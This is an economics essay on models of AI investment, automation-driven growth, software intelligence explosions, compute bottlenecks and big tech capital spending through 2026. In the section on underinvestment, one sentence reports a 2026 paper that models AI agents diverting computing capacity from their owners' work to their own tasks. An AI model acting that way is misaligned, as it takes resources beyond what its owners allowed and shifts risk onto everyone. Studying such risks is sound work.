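Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, which Potlogea and Ho cite to explain why the planner would invest so much upfront.

Suppose full automation would otherwise come in ten years, and extra investment today could bring it forward by one year. The world would then get one more year in which AI does work that now costs $50 trillion. The planner cares about additional output rather than who gets paid, but the gain in output is of similar size. In GATE's production function, a digital workforce as large as the human one would raise output by a factor of 2^0.65, which adds roughly $60 trillion a year.

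At a discount rate of 5% a year, $50 trillion in ten years is worth about $30 trillion today. People will also be richer by then, so a standard rule for a planner with this objective adds η times the growth rate of consumption to the discount rate. With η = 1.45 and 3% growth, the rate is 5% + 1.45 × 3%, or about 9.4%.

| Full automation otherwise arrives in | Value today of one year's speed-up, discounted at 5% | Discounted at 9.4% |
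|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $30 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 20 years | $18 trillion | $8 trillion |

Spending $25 trillion would be worthwhile if it brought full automation forward by about fifteen months, even if AI earned nothing for ten years, because the calculation does not include AI's current revenue.

Expected growth discourages early investment because people would rather consume now than save for a time when they will be rich anyway. If they expected consumption to grow 20% a year, the discount rate would be 34%, and a $50 trillion benefit ten years away would be worth less than $2 trillion today. GATE includes this effect, but Benzell suspects that it is too weak in the model, partly because real people consider their age and remaining lifetime when deciding how much to save.

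### Results with the default settings

When Epoch AI launched *GATE* in March 2025, the model's planner immediately put 20% of world output into AI, which Epoch AI called unrealistic in its launch post. Much of the money came out of investment in ordinary capital. The figures of 24% and $25 trillion come from the June 2025 analysis by Potlogea and Ho. Their other main finding is that world output can grow more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% a year requires automating 50–70%.

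In the default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible", and Fradkin and Benzell put the chance of it at around one in a thousand. In *AI in 2040*, a conversation between its staff, Epoch AI projects growth of about 10% a year by 2035.

Potlogea and Ho were surprised that bottlenecks did so little to slow growth, even when they made them much stricter. The production function shows why. Suppose AI goes from 10% to 30% of tasks and does its share in unlimited quantities, while ordinary capital stays the same. The most that output can then rise is:

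| | Workers move to the remaining tasks | Workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.65 (default) | 51% | 29% |
| ρ = −5 (strictest setting) | 22% | 3% |

Spread over two years, the default gain of 51% is about 23% a year. Stricter bottlenecks more than halve the gain, but they cannot eliminate it while displaced workers can move to tasks that AI can't do. The gain nearly disappears only when tasks are very poor substitutes for each other and workers can't change jobs. The weak effect of bottlenecks therefore depends on how easily people change jobs, and by default GATE lets them do so instantly and at no cost.

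### Spillovers, doubt and stranded workers

Epoch AI built three optional additions to bring the results closer to reality.

GATE accounts for research spillovers with an "R&D wedge", ξ. When a laboratory finds a better training method, rivals copy it and customers get cheaper AI, so the laboratory keeps only part of the benefit and does less research than would be best for the world as a whole. The wedge reproduces this by making the planner act as if each dollar of research spending were only 1/ξ dollars. The planner commits to one plan on this basis and never learns that research is more productive than it assumed.

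With the wedge set to 10, initial investment barely changes. This says little about how much spillovers matter, because the wedge is weaker than it looks. It does not apply to spending on chips at all. In research, it divides R by 10 inside a formula that raises R to the power 0.14, so the return on an extra research dollar falls by only 28%. A real firm that kept a tenth of the benefits would see its return fall by 90%. (The equation for the marginal return in *GATE* would even make research look more attractive, apparently because a division by ξ is missing.)

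Another addition to the model makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The planner considers several possible curves linking compute to task automation. The curves are identical at first, but all except one flatten out before full automation. As AI passes each plateau, the planner rules out the curve that ended there. In an example from Epoch AI, investors start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at four-fifths and a 20% chance that it reaches all of them. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the example splits the discarded 50% evenly between the other two outcomes, giving them 55% and 45%. The paper's formula keeps the remaining odds in proportion, so it would give 60% and 40%.

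Doubt about full automation reduces investment much more than the wedge does. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it reaches all of them. Together with the wedge, this reduced initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still around $16 trillion, or more than forty times what the largest cloud companies spent. In these runs, though, the most optimistic scenario the planner considers always turns out to be true, so the economy never plateaus unless the user rules out full automation from the beginning.

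The last addition stops workers from changing tasks, as in the right-hand column of the table above. With all three additions, once AI has automated 40% of tasks, the economy still grows 12% a year, comparable to the fastest growth in twentieth-century East Asia. Growth is again above 30% around full automation.

### Is the world underinvesting?

Potlogea and Ho conclude that their results should move people at least somewhat towards thinking that the world invests too little in AI, but say they can't determine why actual spending is so much lower. The explanations they consider include taxes, regulation, investors' dislike of unfamiliar risks, and the possibility that investors can see flaws in the model.

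The gap between the planner's investment and actual spending is much smaller in chips than in dollars. GATE starts with enough chips for 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and Epoch AI estimates that actual spending on compute at that point is $200 billion a year. By the adjustment-cost formula, $200 billion buys new chips equal to 1.3 times the existing stock. If the planner spent all $25 trillion on chips, it would get 5.5 times the stock, at about 460 times the list price. So 125 times as much money buys a little over four times as many chips, or 3.5 times as many if half the money went to research instead. Most of the $25 trillion therefore covers the extra cost of adding chips quickly, and the total depends heavily on an exponent that Epoch AI chose by judgement.

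Much of the remaining gap comes from the difference between a planner and firms. The planner collects every benefit of automation and is certain it will come. Suppose the firms investing expect to keep a tenth of the $20 trillion value of a one-year speed-up, calculated earlier, and give full automation a 50% chance. The speed-up is then worth $1 trillion to them. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows that firms could accept GATE's assumptions about the technology and still spend roughly what they spend now.

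The model also leaves out several things that would make compute less valuable in the near term:

- Robots. GATE assumes that AI software can replace a miner or a cleaner without any extra equipment.
- Diffusion. The planner puts AI to work as soon as that is worthwhile, whereas real organisations take years to change how they work.
- Market power. A company with few competitors might limit the supply of digital workers to keep their price up.

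Changing the settings doesn't make up for these omissions. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic values that the online simulator accepts, the simulated world economy still grew 10% in 2030. He argues that a model of this kind should at least allow for the possibility that AI does not take off. Fradkin moved the threshold for new automation closer to full automation, from the point where 55% of the distance from the starting run is left to the point where 40% is left. This delayed the jump in growth by a year. He thinks nobody has any idea what the right value is.

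More recent data would widen the gap, because algorithms and chips have both been improving faster than the starting rates GATE assumes, and faster progress brings the benefits sooner. If the model is wrong about how much to invest, the error is probably in its assumptions about the economy and investors.

Even if we accounted for spillovers correctly, we would not know whether the world invests too little. Fradkin guesses that firms' failure to capture the benefits outweighs any tendency to overspend in a race. Golub is less sure that there is too little AI research. In a market where the winner takes most of the profit, companies may overinvest to secure a claim on it. They also don't bear all the harm from the dangers they create, such as biological weapons or political instability. GATE's planner ignores these dangers too, because its objective includes only consumption. Pinter (2026),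 in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models one such danger, in which AI agents divert computing capacity from their owners' work to their own tasks and so raise the risk of a loss that everyone shares. The market may build too much AI capacity in his single-sector version, but it builds too little in one sector of a two-sector example.

On balance, GATE gives a good reason why heavy spending on AI can make sense before AI earns much, but it is a poor guide to how much the world should spend. To argue that the world is investing too little requires evidence about spillovers, and GATE has very little.

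Two models from 2026 handle the problem differently. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* presents one of them, DICE-AI, in which the best rate of AI investment falls and then rises.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) attributes this path to two effects. AI speeds up research, where early spending has the highest return because ideas become harder to find. It also automates tasks, where the benefits build up slowly and justify more spending later. GATE includes only the automation effect, yet its spending starts high, probably because its planner can reach full automation sooner by spending more.

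Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, avoid the investment question by taking the path of AI capabilities as given. They work out how three such paths would affect the economy up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by then, far below any result Benzell could get from GATE's simulator.

### The end of automation and the missing researchers

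GATE's results are unreliable near and after full automation, the point that matters most for very large training runs. Training is valuable in the model mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do now. Once AI can do all of them, the planner has no reason to continue training, and the compute devoted to it falls to zero. Epoch AI acknowledges that in reality there may be valuable tasks beyond human ability that would justify further training. GATE is still somewhat informative about the approach to full automation.

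Some critics think GATE is too cautious. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviews the paper after spending about three hours on it. He calls its assumptions fatal because they effectively ignore superhuman AI, which might do research much better than people or build chip factories much faster. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely.

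Greenblatt also points out that the planner divides compute between training and inference and sets none aside for experiments, although he believes that research uses more compute than either. Denain and Wu's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending supports him. A planner who also had to pay for experiments would get smaller training runs for the same money, but might get better algorithms sooner.

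His main objection is that progress in chips and algorithms in the model depends on dollars, and a dollar buys the same amount of research whether or not AI could do the work of a thousand scientists. AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend. In Davidson's model, by contrast, AI does a growing share of the research itself.

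## Can AI's own output speed up and pay for the next round?

AI can speed up its own development in two ways. In the output loop, AI raises economic output, part of the extra output buys more chips, and those chips run more AI. In the research loop, AI finds better algorithms, so the same spending on chips provides more effective compute.

The output loop adds little to the size of training runs until AI can do nearly all work, including physical work. The research loop could become strong much earlier. OpenAI's own figures from 2026 suggest that it has begun, but they don't show how strong it is.

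### When money can buy labour

With labour earning 70% of income, the standard production function can be written as

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

In an ordinary economy, savings can buy more machines but can't add workers. Doubling the machines raises output by only 23%, so growth fades unless technology keeps improving. If AI can do any job, savings can buy labour too. Doubling both labour and machines doubles output, which pays for twice as much investment. Growth then continues at a steady rate even if technology doesn't improve, and accelerates if it does.

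Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how fast that steady rate could be. They call growth explosive when world output rises more than 30% a year. With technology constant and a share s of output going to investment, their model passes that mark if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

The cost estimate assumes that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. At 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar of chips, the chips for one worker cost $15,000. The economy then has to invest 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

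The calculation assumes that AI workers lose value much more slowly than 30% a year. But chips lose roughly 30% of their value each year, which is the rate GATE uses. With that rate for chips and 5% for other capital, growth in the example drops from 30% to about 10%. Growth would return to 30% if an AI worker cost about $7,000. Chip performance per dollar now improves by about 50% a year, which would bring the cost down to that level in two years. The correction therefore weakens the example but doesn't refute the argument.

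Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens when part of the output pays for research. Suppose output rises by 1% and investment rises with it. The capital stock, which now includes AI workers, eventually grows by 1% and adds β% to output. The extra research improves technology by a further λ/φ%, where λ measures what more research effort achieves and φ how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth feeds on itself if

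β + λ/φ > 1

The estimate used for λ/φ in the American economy as a whole is 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. A common assumption is that β equals 1.

Land and minerals would hold β below 1, since nobody can manufacture more of them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts natural resources' share of income below 5%, which leaves β at 0.95 or more. With β at 0.95, output would grow 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times as fast as technology, even if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of research spending. Today, capital earns about a third of income, so the multiple is 1.5. Technology that improves 1% a year would therefore give 20% growth instead of 1.5%.

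### An AI workforce that doubles every year

In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham gives a simple example of the output loop. He supposes that the United States has 100 million AI workers and that their number doubles every year. Each can do anything a person can, including physical work through a robot. He writes that output would at first rise by a third each year, but with a two-thirds labour share, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59%.

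The full effect is delayed because people make up most of the workforce at the start and factories take time to build. The table adds 165 million human workers and starts with capital worth three years' output. In the last column, the economy invests 20% of its output and capital wears out at 5% a year. Technology stays constant.

| Year | AI workers | Growth if capital is fixed | Growth if savings add capital |
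|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 800 million | 43% | 46% |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 54% | 61% |
| 9 | 51 billion | 58% | 84% |

Output is six times its starting level by year five. Cunningham expects output to be doubling every year "pretty soon", but in this version it is still growing more slowly than that after nine years.

He doesn't think slow adoption would change much. If firms close only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, and potential output is 32 times higher after five years, actual output still doubles. This assumes potential output doubles every year from the start. With the potential output in the table, the same delay limits growth in year five to about 14%, which would still be extraordinary for a rich country.

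The example assumes the doubling of the workforce, so it shows what the loop could do but not whether anyone would pay for it. It also assumes that AI can replace people at every task.

### The work that AI cannot do

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth economists at Stanford, think the tasks still left to humans will hold growth down for decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they call these tasks weak links. They measure the bottleneck effect with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative.

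Suppose AI performs tasks that account for a share s of GDP in unlimited quantity, and nothing else changes. The most that output can be multiplied by is

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| All cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All but 5% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

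Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, unlimited AI for every job that someone could do at a computer gives the economy a one-time boost of less than a fifth. Davidson's best guess for ρ corresponds to σ = 0.67, and GATE's default corresponds to about 0.6. The choice of σ hardly matters for software, but it changes the ceiling on output a hundredfold when AI can do all but 5% of the economy.

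The formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If all cognitive workers moved to physical work and were equally good at it, the gain with σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. In an economy where people once did every task and now do only the last 5%, moving everyone to those tasks would raise the ceiling from 3.6 to about 72.

Some forecasts are low because they assume that AI will affect little of the economy. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, a figure Jones and Tonetti cite. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find 23% of those worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. Average cost savings of about 14% on the automated tasks would then raise productivity by about 0.7% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of these inputs and estimated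 a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's cost savings come from experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier, so his estimate is a forecast for a limited technology and has almost no bearing on AGI.

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas, and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030, and the equations give infinite income around 2060.

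The slower scenario rests on weak data. Its estimate of how quickly firms automated tasks in the past came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and the paper calls this a "heroic measurement". Based on that estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the figure falls to 0.1 points. In the simulation, growth also looks the same for the next 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks for good or none, so people couldn't use it to tell early on which future they are in.

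Bayesian Investor's blog critique, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts growth in the computer-industry scenario at 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because they think automation will happen earlier than the paper allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces the disagreement largely to weak links.

Much of the dispute is about what AI will be able to do. Cunningham answers the bottleneck argument by saying that if some tasks still need people, AGI has not arrived. This follows from his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. AI that could do all cognitive work but no physical work would still face the ceiling in the table's middle row. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the world after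 that point, and they put the odds of reaching it and then seeing explosive growth this century at about even. They consider regulation a serious obstacle, though it might require lasting cooperation between governments.

So both sides can be right about different periods. The bottleneck argument is strong for the years before robots can do most physical work, and those are the years that matter for the training run that first reaches AGI.

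### When AI research speeds itself up

An AI company could automate its own research first, so the research loop could start before robots are available or the rest of the economy is automated. The simulation by Jones and Tonetti rules this out by assuming that a single process automates both goods production and research.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ask what would happen if AI took over all research at an AI company whose stock of chips stayed the same. Let S be the quality of AI software, L the amount of research labour and C the compute for experiments. Software improves at the rate

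g(S) = constant × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

Here α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. A λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does the research, better software means more research labour, so L rises in proportion to S. C is constant, and the equation reduces to

g(S) = constant × S^(αλ − β)

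Progress accelerates if αλ is greater than β, or

r = αλ / β > 1

This is the r of the semi-endogenous growth models, applied to AI software. If r is 1, software keeps improving at the same rate. If r is below 1, research still gets a one-off boost when AI takes it over, but progress then slows.

The best data on r come from computer vision. Davidson and Houlden adjust that figure five times to get an estimate for an AI company in about 2030:

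| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision: doublings of training efficiency per doubling of research | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies improve models after the main training too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger systems on which to find new gains | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out by 2030 | 1.2 |

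They consider values from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible and estimate about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. Their median is close to the 1.25 that Davidson used for software in 2023, although he reached it by a different method.

The result depends heavily on the second row, where they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. Their evidence comes from toy experiments with small models, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without this step, the remaining adjustments give about 0.6, and progress slows down.

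Even at 1.2, with their median values for α and λ (0.5 and 0.6), each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. They assume that it replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Because the same chips have to run all the experiments, they expect software to improve only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, which would shorten a three-month doubling to eleven days.

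Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Their median guess is that progress speeds up until training efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude, then slows as software approaches its limits. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

They leave out growth in chips, which would help. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each kind of feedback would be enough on its own to sustain acceleration at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips.

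*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research loop, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, with the output loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, where AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

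An infinite result means only that the model omits whatever would prevent it in reality. "Explosive" in that paper means that the growth rate keeps rising, which it could do for a long time before reaching 30%. Still, the contrast with the other camp is large: six years with 5% automation outside software, against 2060 in the fastest scenario by Jones and Tonetti. Much of the difference probably comes from letting AI research advance faster than the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti would doubt that it will.

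### Do experiments need ever more compute?

A thousand AI researchers with the compute of ten may spend most of their time waiting for results. The formula for r assumes a middle position, in which labour can partly make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for acceleration in the other cases as well. In the symbols used above, with σ now measuring how easily research labour replaces compute:

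| Labour and compute in research | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ > 1) | λ > β |
| In between (σ = 1) | αλ > β, the same as r > 1 |
| Poor substitutes (σ < 1) | β < 0, so improvements get easier to find |

With Davidson and Houlden's median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, progress accelerates easily if labour and compute are good substitutes, only just in the middle case, and not at all if they are poor substitutes. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

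They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by buying so much more of it that its share of research costs rose. This happens when one input readily replaces another, and the resulting estimate is σ = 2.58.

But a researcher may need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest model, and those models grew faster than computing got cheaper. The price of a near-frontier experiment therefore rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. With compute priced this way, the estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

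Both estimates use the same 27 observations, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later breakdown of OpenAI's spending that year implies that compute for other research cost about nine times as much as the final runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed, Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of such experiments stayed constant.

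Davidson and Houlden draw the opposite conclusion from the same growth in model size. They argue that if algorithms have improved quickly even though companies have not been able to run more near-frontier experiments, a shortage of such experiments can't be much of an obstacle. This is a fair point about the past, when the number of researchers grew moderately, but it is less convincing for a 900-fold increase in research labour. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that many algorithmic gains appear only in large runs also supports the sceptics, because researchers may have to run large experiments to find those gains.

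Another obstacle is that training a new system from scratch takes months, though Eth and Davidson (2025) think there are possible workarounds. Davidson and Houlden tested one workaround, which uses some of the progress in software to shorten training runs, and their broad conclusions held.

### What AI companies have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the ratio had been below one. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

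If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, research labour would have grown 4.1-fold. In the model by Davidson and Houlden, this growth would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast if the agents count as extra people working in parallel, and twice as fast if they count as faster thinking. Treating the two days as equal probably overvalues agents where research depends on judgement, and it may undervalue them for routine code. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

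Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by November OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run OpenAI's models. The tasks that agents do badly are the weak links in a laboratory's research, and they will take up more and more of researchers' time.

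OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company's stock of chips grew a lot over the same period, so the increase is not due to the agents alone. OpenAI says compute is a limit that may matter more as other obstacles shrink, and it expects overall progress to be slower than its activity figures suggest.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% within a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments they wanted to run, which suggests that chips are scarce, as the compute-bottleneck argument would predict.

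Measures of the resulting models are harder to interpret. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training, and OpenAI has published it for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

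An AI research loop would produce such a break, but so would other causes. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used chips it already had for larger runs. This explanation fits the timing and doesn't require AI to do the research.

Broader measures show no such break in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The evaluation group METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how much they gain from longer answers. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that the perplexity measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

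Growth in Epoch AI's capability index did speed up earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still running in late 2026, finds that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's speedup came before coding agents were very useful and coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training later.

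There is good evidence that AI does a large amount of work in AI research, but much weaker evidence that this makes progress faster. A clean test would measure how fast algorithms improve while compute stays constant, but compute keeps growing because companies keep buying more chips.

### Larger runs or better algorithms

The output loop favours larger training runs, since all it provides is money for chips. But it would add little to the current growth in training budgets, which rise 3.5-fold (0.54 OOMs) a year, mainly because companies devote a growing share of world output to them. If AI did all cognitive work and made the economy 19% bigger, a budget that was a fixed share of output would grow by 0.08 OOMs once, which is less than two months of growth at the current pace.

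Growth in output becomes important once spending reaches its limit as a share of the economy, such as the 1% of world output in Davidson's 2023 model. Even if output then grew 30% a year, the budget for a run would take almost nine years to grow tenfold. With better chips, a run with ten times as many FLOP would become affordable in about three and a half years.

The research loop could make such runs unnecessary. Davidson and Houlden equate a year of recent progress with a tenfold increase in effective compute. Three years' worth of such progress from software alone would therefore give a company as much effective compute as a run a thousand times larger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who already sees efficiency gains as a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

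The company would first need AI that can take over its research, and training that AI may take a very large run. Davidson and Houlden assume 10²⁸ FLOP in a rough calculation, about 20 times the size of Grok 4's run. After that, larger runs might be unnecessary but still worth buying, because a company with better algorithms gets more from each additional chip and may have rivals with the same algorithms.

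If researchers need near-frontier experiments, a larger run also makes each experiment more expensive, so the same research budget pays for fewer of them. A company in that position can't rely on the research loop alone and has to keep buying chips. Each chip it adds to the largest run is one that its AI researchers can't use for experiments.

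## What does today's spending say investors expect?

The five companies that build most AI infrastructure are spending as if AI will soon add about $1.5 trillion a year to output. That is a lot for one industry, but AGI would be worth tens of trillions. Their spending began to rise sharply in 2024, earlier than Davidson's model would predict, but is still tiny compared with what GATE's planner would choose.

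Budgets show what managers believe about AGI. Judging by long-term interest rates, lenders do not seem confident that it will arrive in the next few decades, though current rates are consistent with a real chance that it will.

### The record

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings. Their 2026 figures are mostly company forecasts, and the 2027 figures are their own estimates because no company has published one. The table adds the guidance companies gave in October 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists for all but Oracle.

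| $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (latest) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | about 80 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 800–820 | 1,090 |

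Oracle's latest figure, about $80 billion for calendar 2026, is a rough calculation. The company spent $28.5 billion in the quarter it reported in September (24/7 Wall St., *Oracle Q1 FY2027*, 2026), and its spending guidance for the fiscal year to May 2027 is $90–95 billion (Holloway, *Oracle Q1 Results*, 2026). The calculation assumes that Oracle met its target for the previous fiscal year and will spread the rest of this fiscal year's spending evenly.

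The table exaggerates the jump from 2025 to 2026. Microsoft's 2025 figure covers the twelve months to June 2025, and the company spent another $49 billion in the next six months. Fitzgerald makes a cleaner comparison, finding that the four largest spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about two-thirds of the company's capex in that quarter, and the rest went to things like warehouses and logistics. Higher prices explain part of the increase. When Meta raised its forecast in April, it cited more expensive components.

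Even so, the sums are large by historical standards. Wachter and Wachter put the five firms' spending at 0.6% of American GDP in 2022 and, using the June forecast, 2.4% in 2026. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend a trillion dollars in total, close to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $985 billion for the same four.

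### An early wake-up

Overall, investors seem to have woken up. Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, rose by half in 2024 and has accelerated since. It grew more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026, or about 75% a year. In Davidson's model, world spending on chips grows about 25% a year after investors wake up, so it would only have roughly doubled over those three years.

The two rates measure different things, though. Davidson's 25% covers chips of every kind, and AI companies can grow faster than that for a while by outbidding phone and laptop makers. In his model, the largest training run also takes a rising share of all chips, so its budget grows about 2.6- to 3.7-fold a year. Capex covers far more than one run but far less than the whole chip market, so after a wake-up his model would predict capex growth roughly between that of the chip market and that of the largest run's budget.

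The timing fits Davidson's model less well. With his best-guess settings, investors start increasing spending rapidly when the largest run reaches about 5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, counted with 2020 algorithms. Even if algorithms had improved tenfold every year from 2020 to 2024, a run of GPT-4's size would have provided only about 2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP, a twenty-fifth of that amount. Either investors reacted to promising demonstrations, as Davidson thought they might, or AI can do its first valuable tasks with much less compute than he guessed. The spending figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

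Companies also did not all raise their spending at the same time. Microsoft's spending rose 57% in the fiscal year to June 2024, while Oracle's fell. Combined spending guidance for the four largest spenders rose from at least $640 billion in January 2026 to $720–740 billion in October. These companies seem to be learning as they go and running into limits on supply. Microsoft cut its latest forecast by $5 billion only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its finance chief says in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) that demand still exceeds supply.

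GATE's planner, which has full information, starts by investing 24% of world output in AI. The five firms' 2026 budgets total about 0.8% of world output. If those budgets kept growing 75% a year, they would reach the planner's initial 24% in about 2032.

### What the spending has to earn

Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor at Wharton and an investor at the hedge fund Point72, work backwards from capex to the beliefs that would justify it. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector produces

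Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where K is capital, z is productivity and α is one-third. In the AI sector, z occasionally jumps. Economists have long used similar models for rare disasters such as wars, which destroy capital as well as lowering productivity. A boom makes existing capital more productive but adds none, so companies suddenly have too few chips.

A company keeps buying capital until the last dollar only just covers its yearly cost:

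α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

Here r is the return investors require, set at 15%, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, set at 25%. An extra $100 of AI capital therefore has to bring in $40 a year.

Suppose that AI becomes more useful and z rises 2.7-fold. An extra $100 of capital would then bring in $77 a year. Companies buy more capital, which lowers the return on each further $100, until that return is back at $40. They then own 2.7 times as much capital as before. Desired capital rises in proportion to productivity, so we can use the growth of the capital stock to infer how big a productivity jump managers expect.

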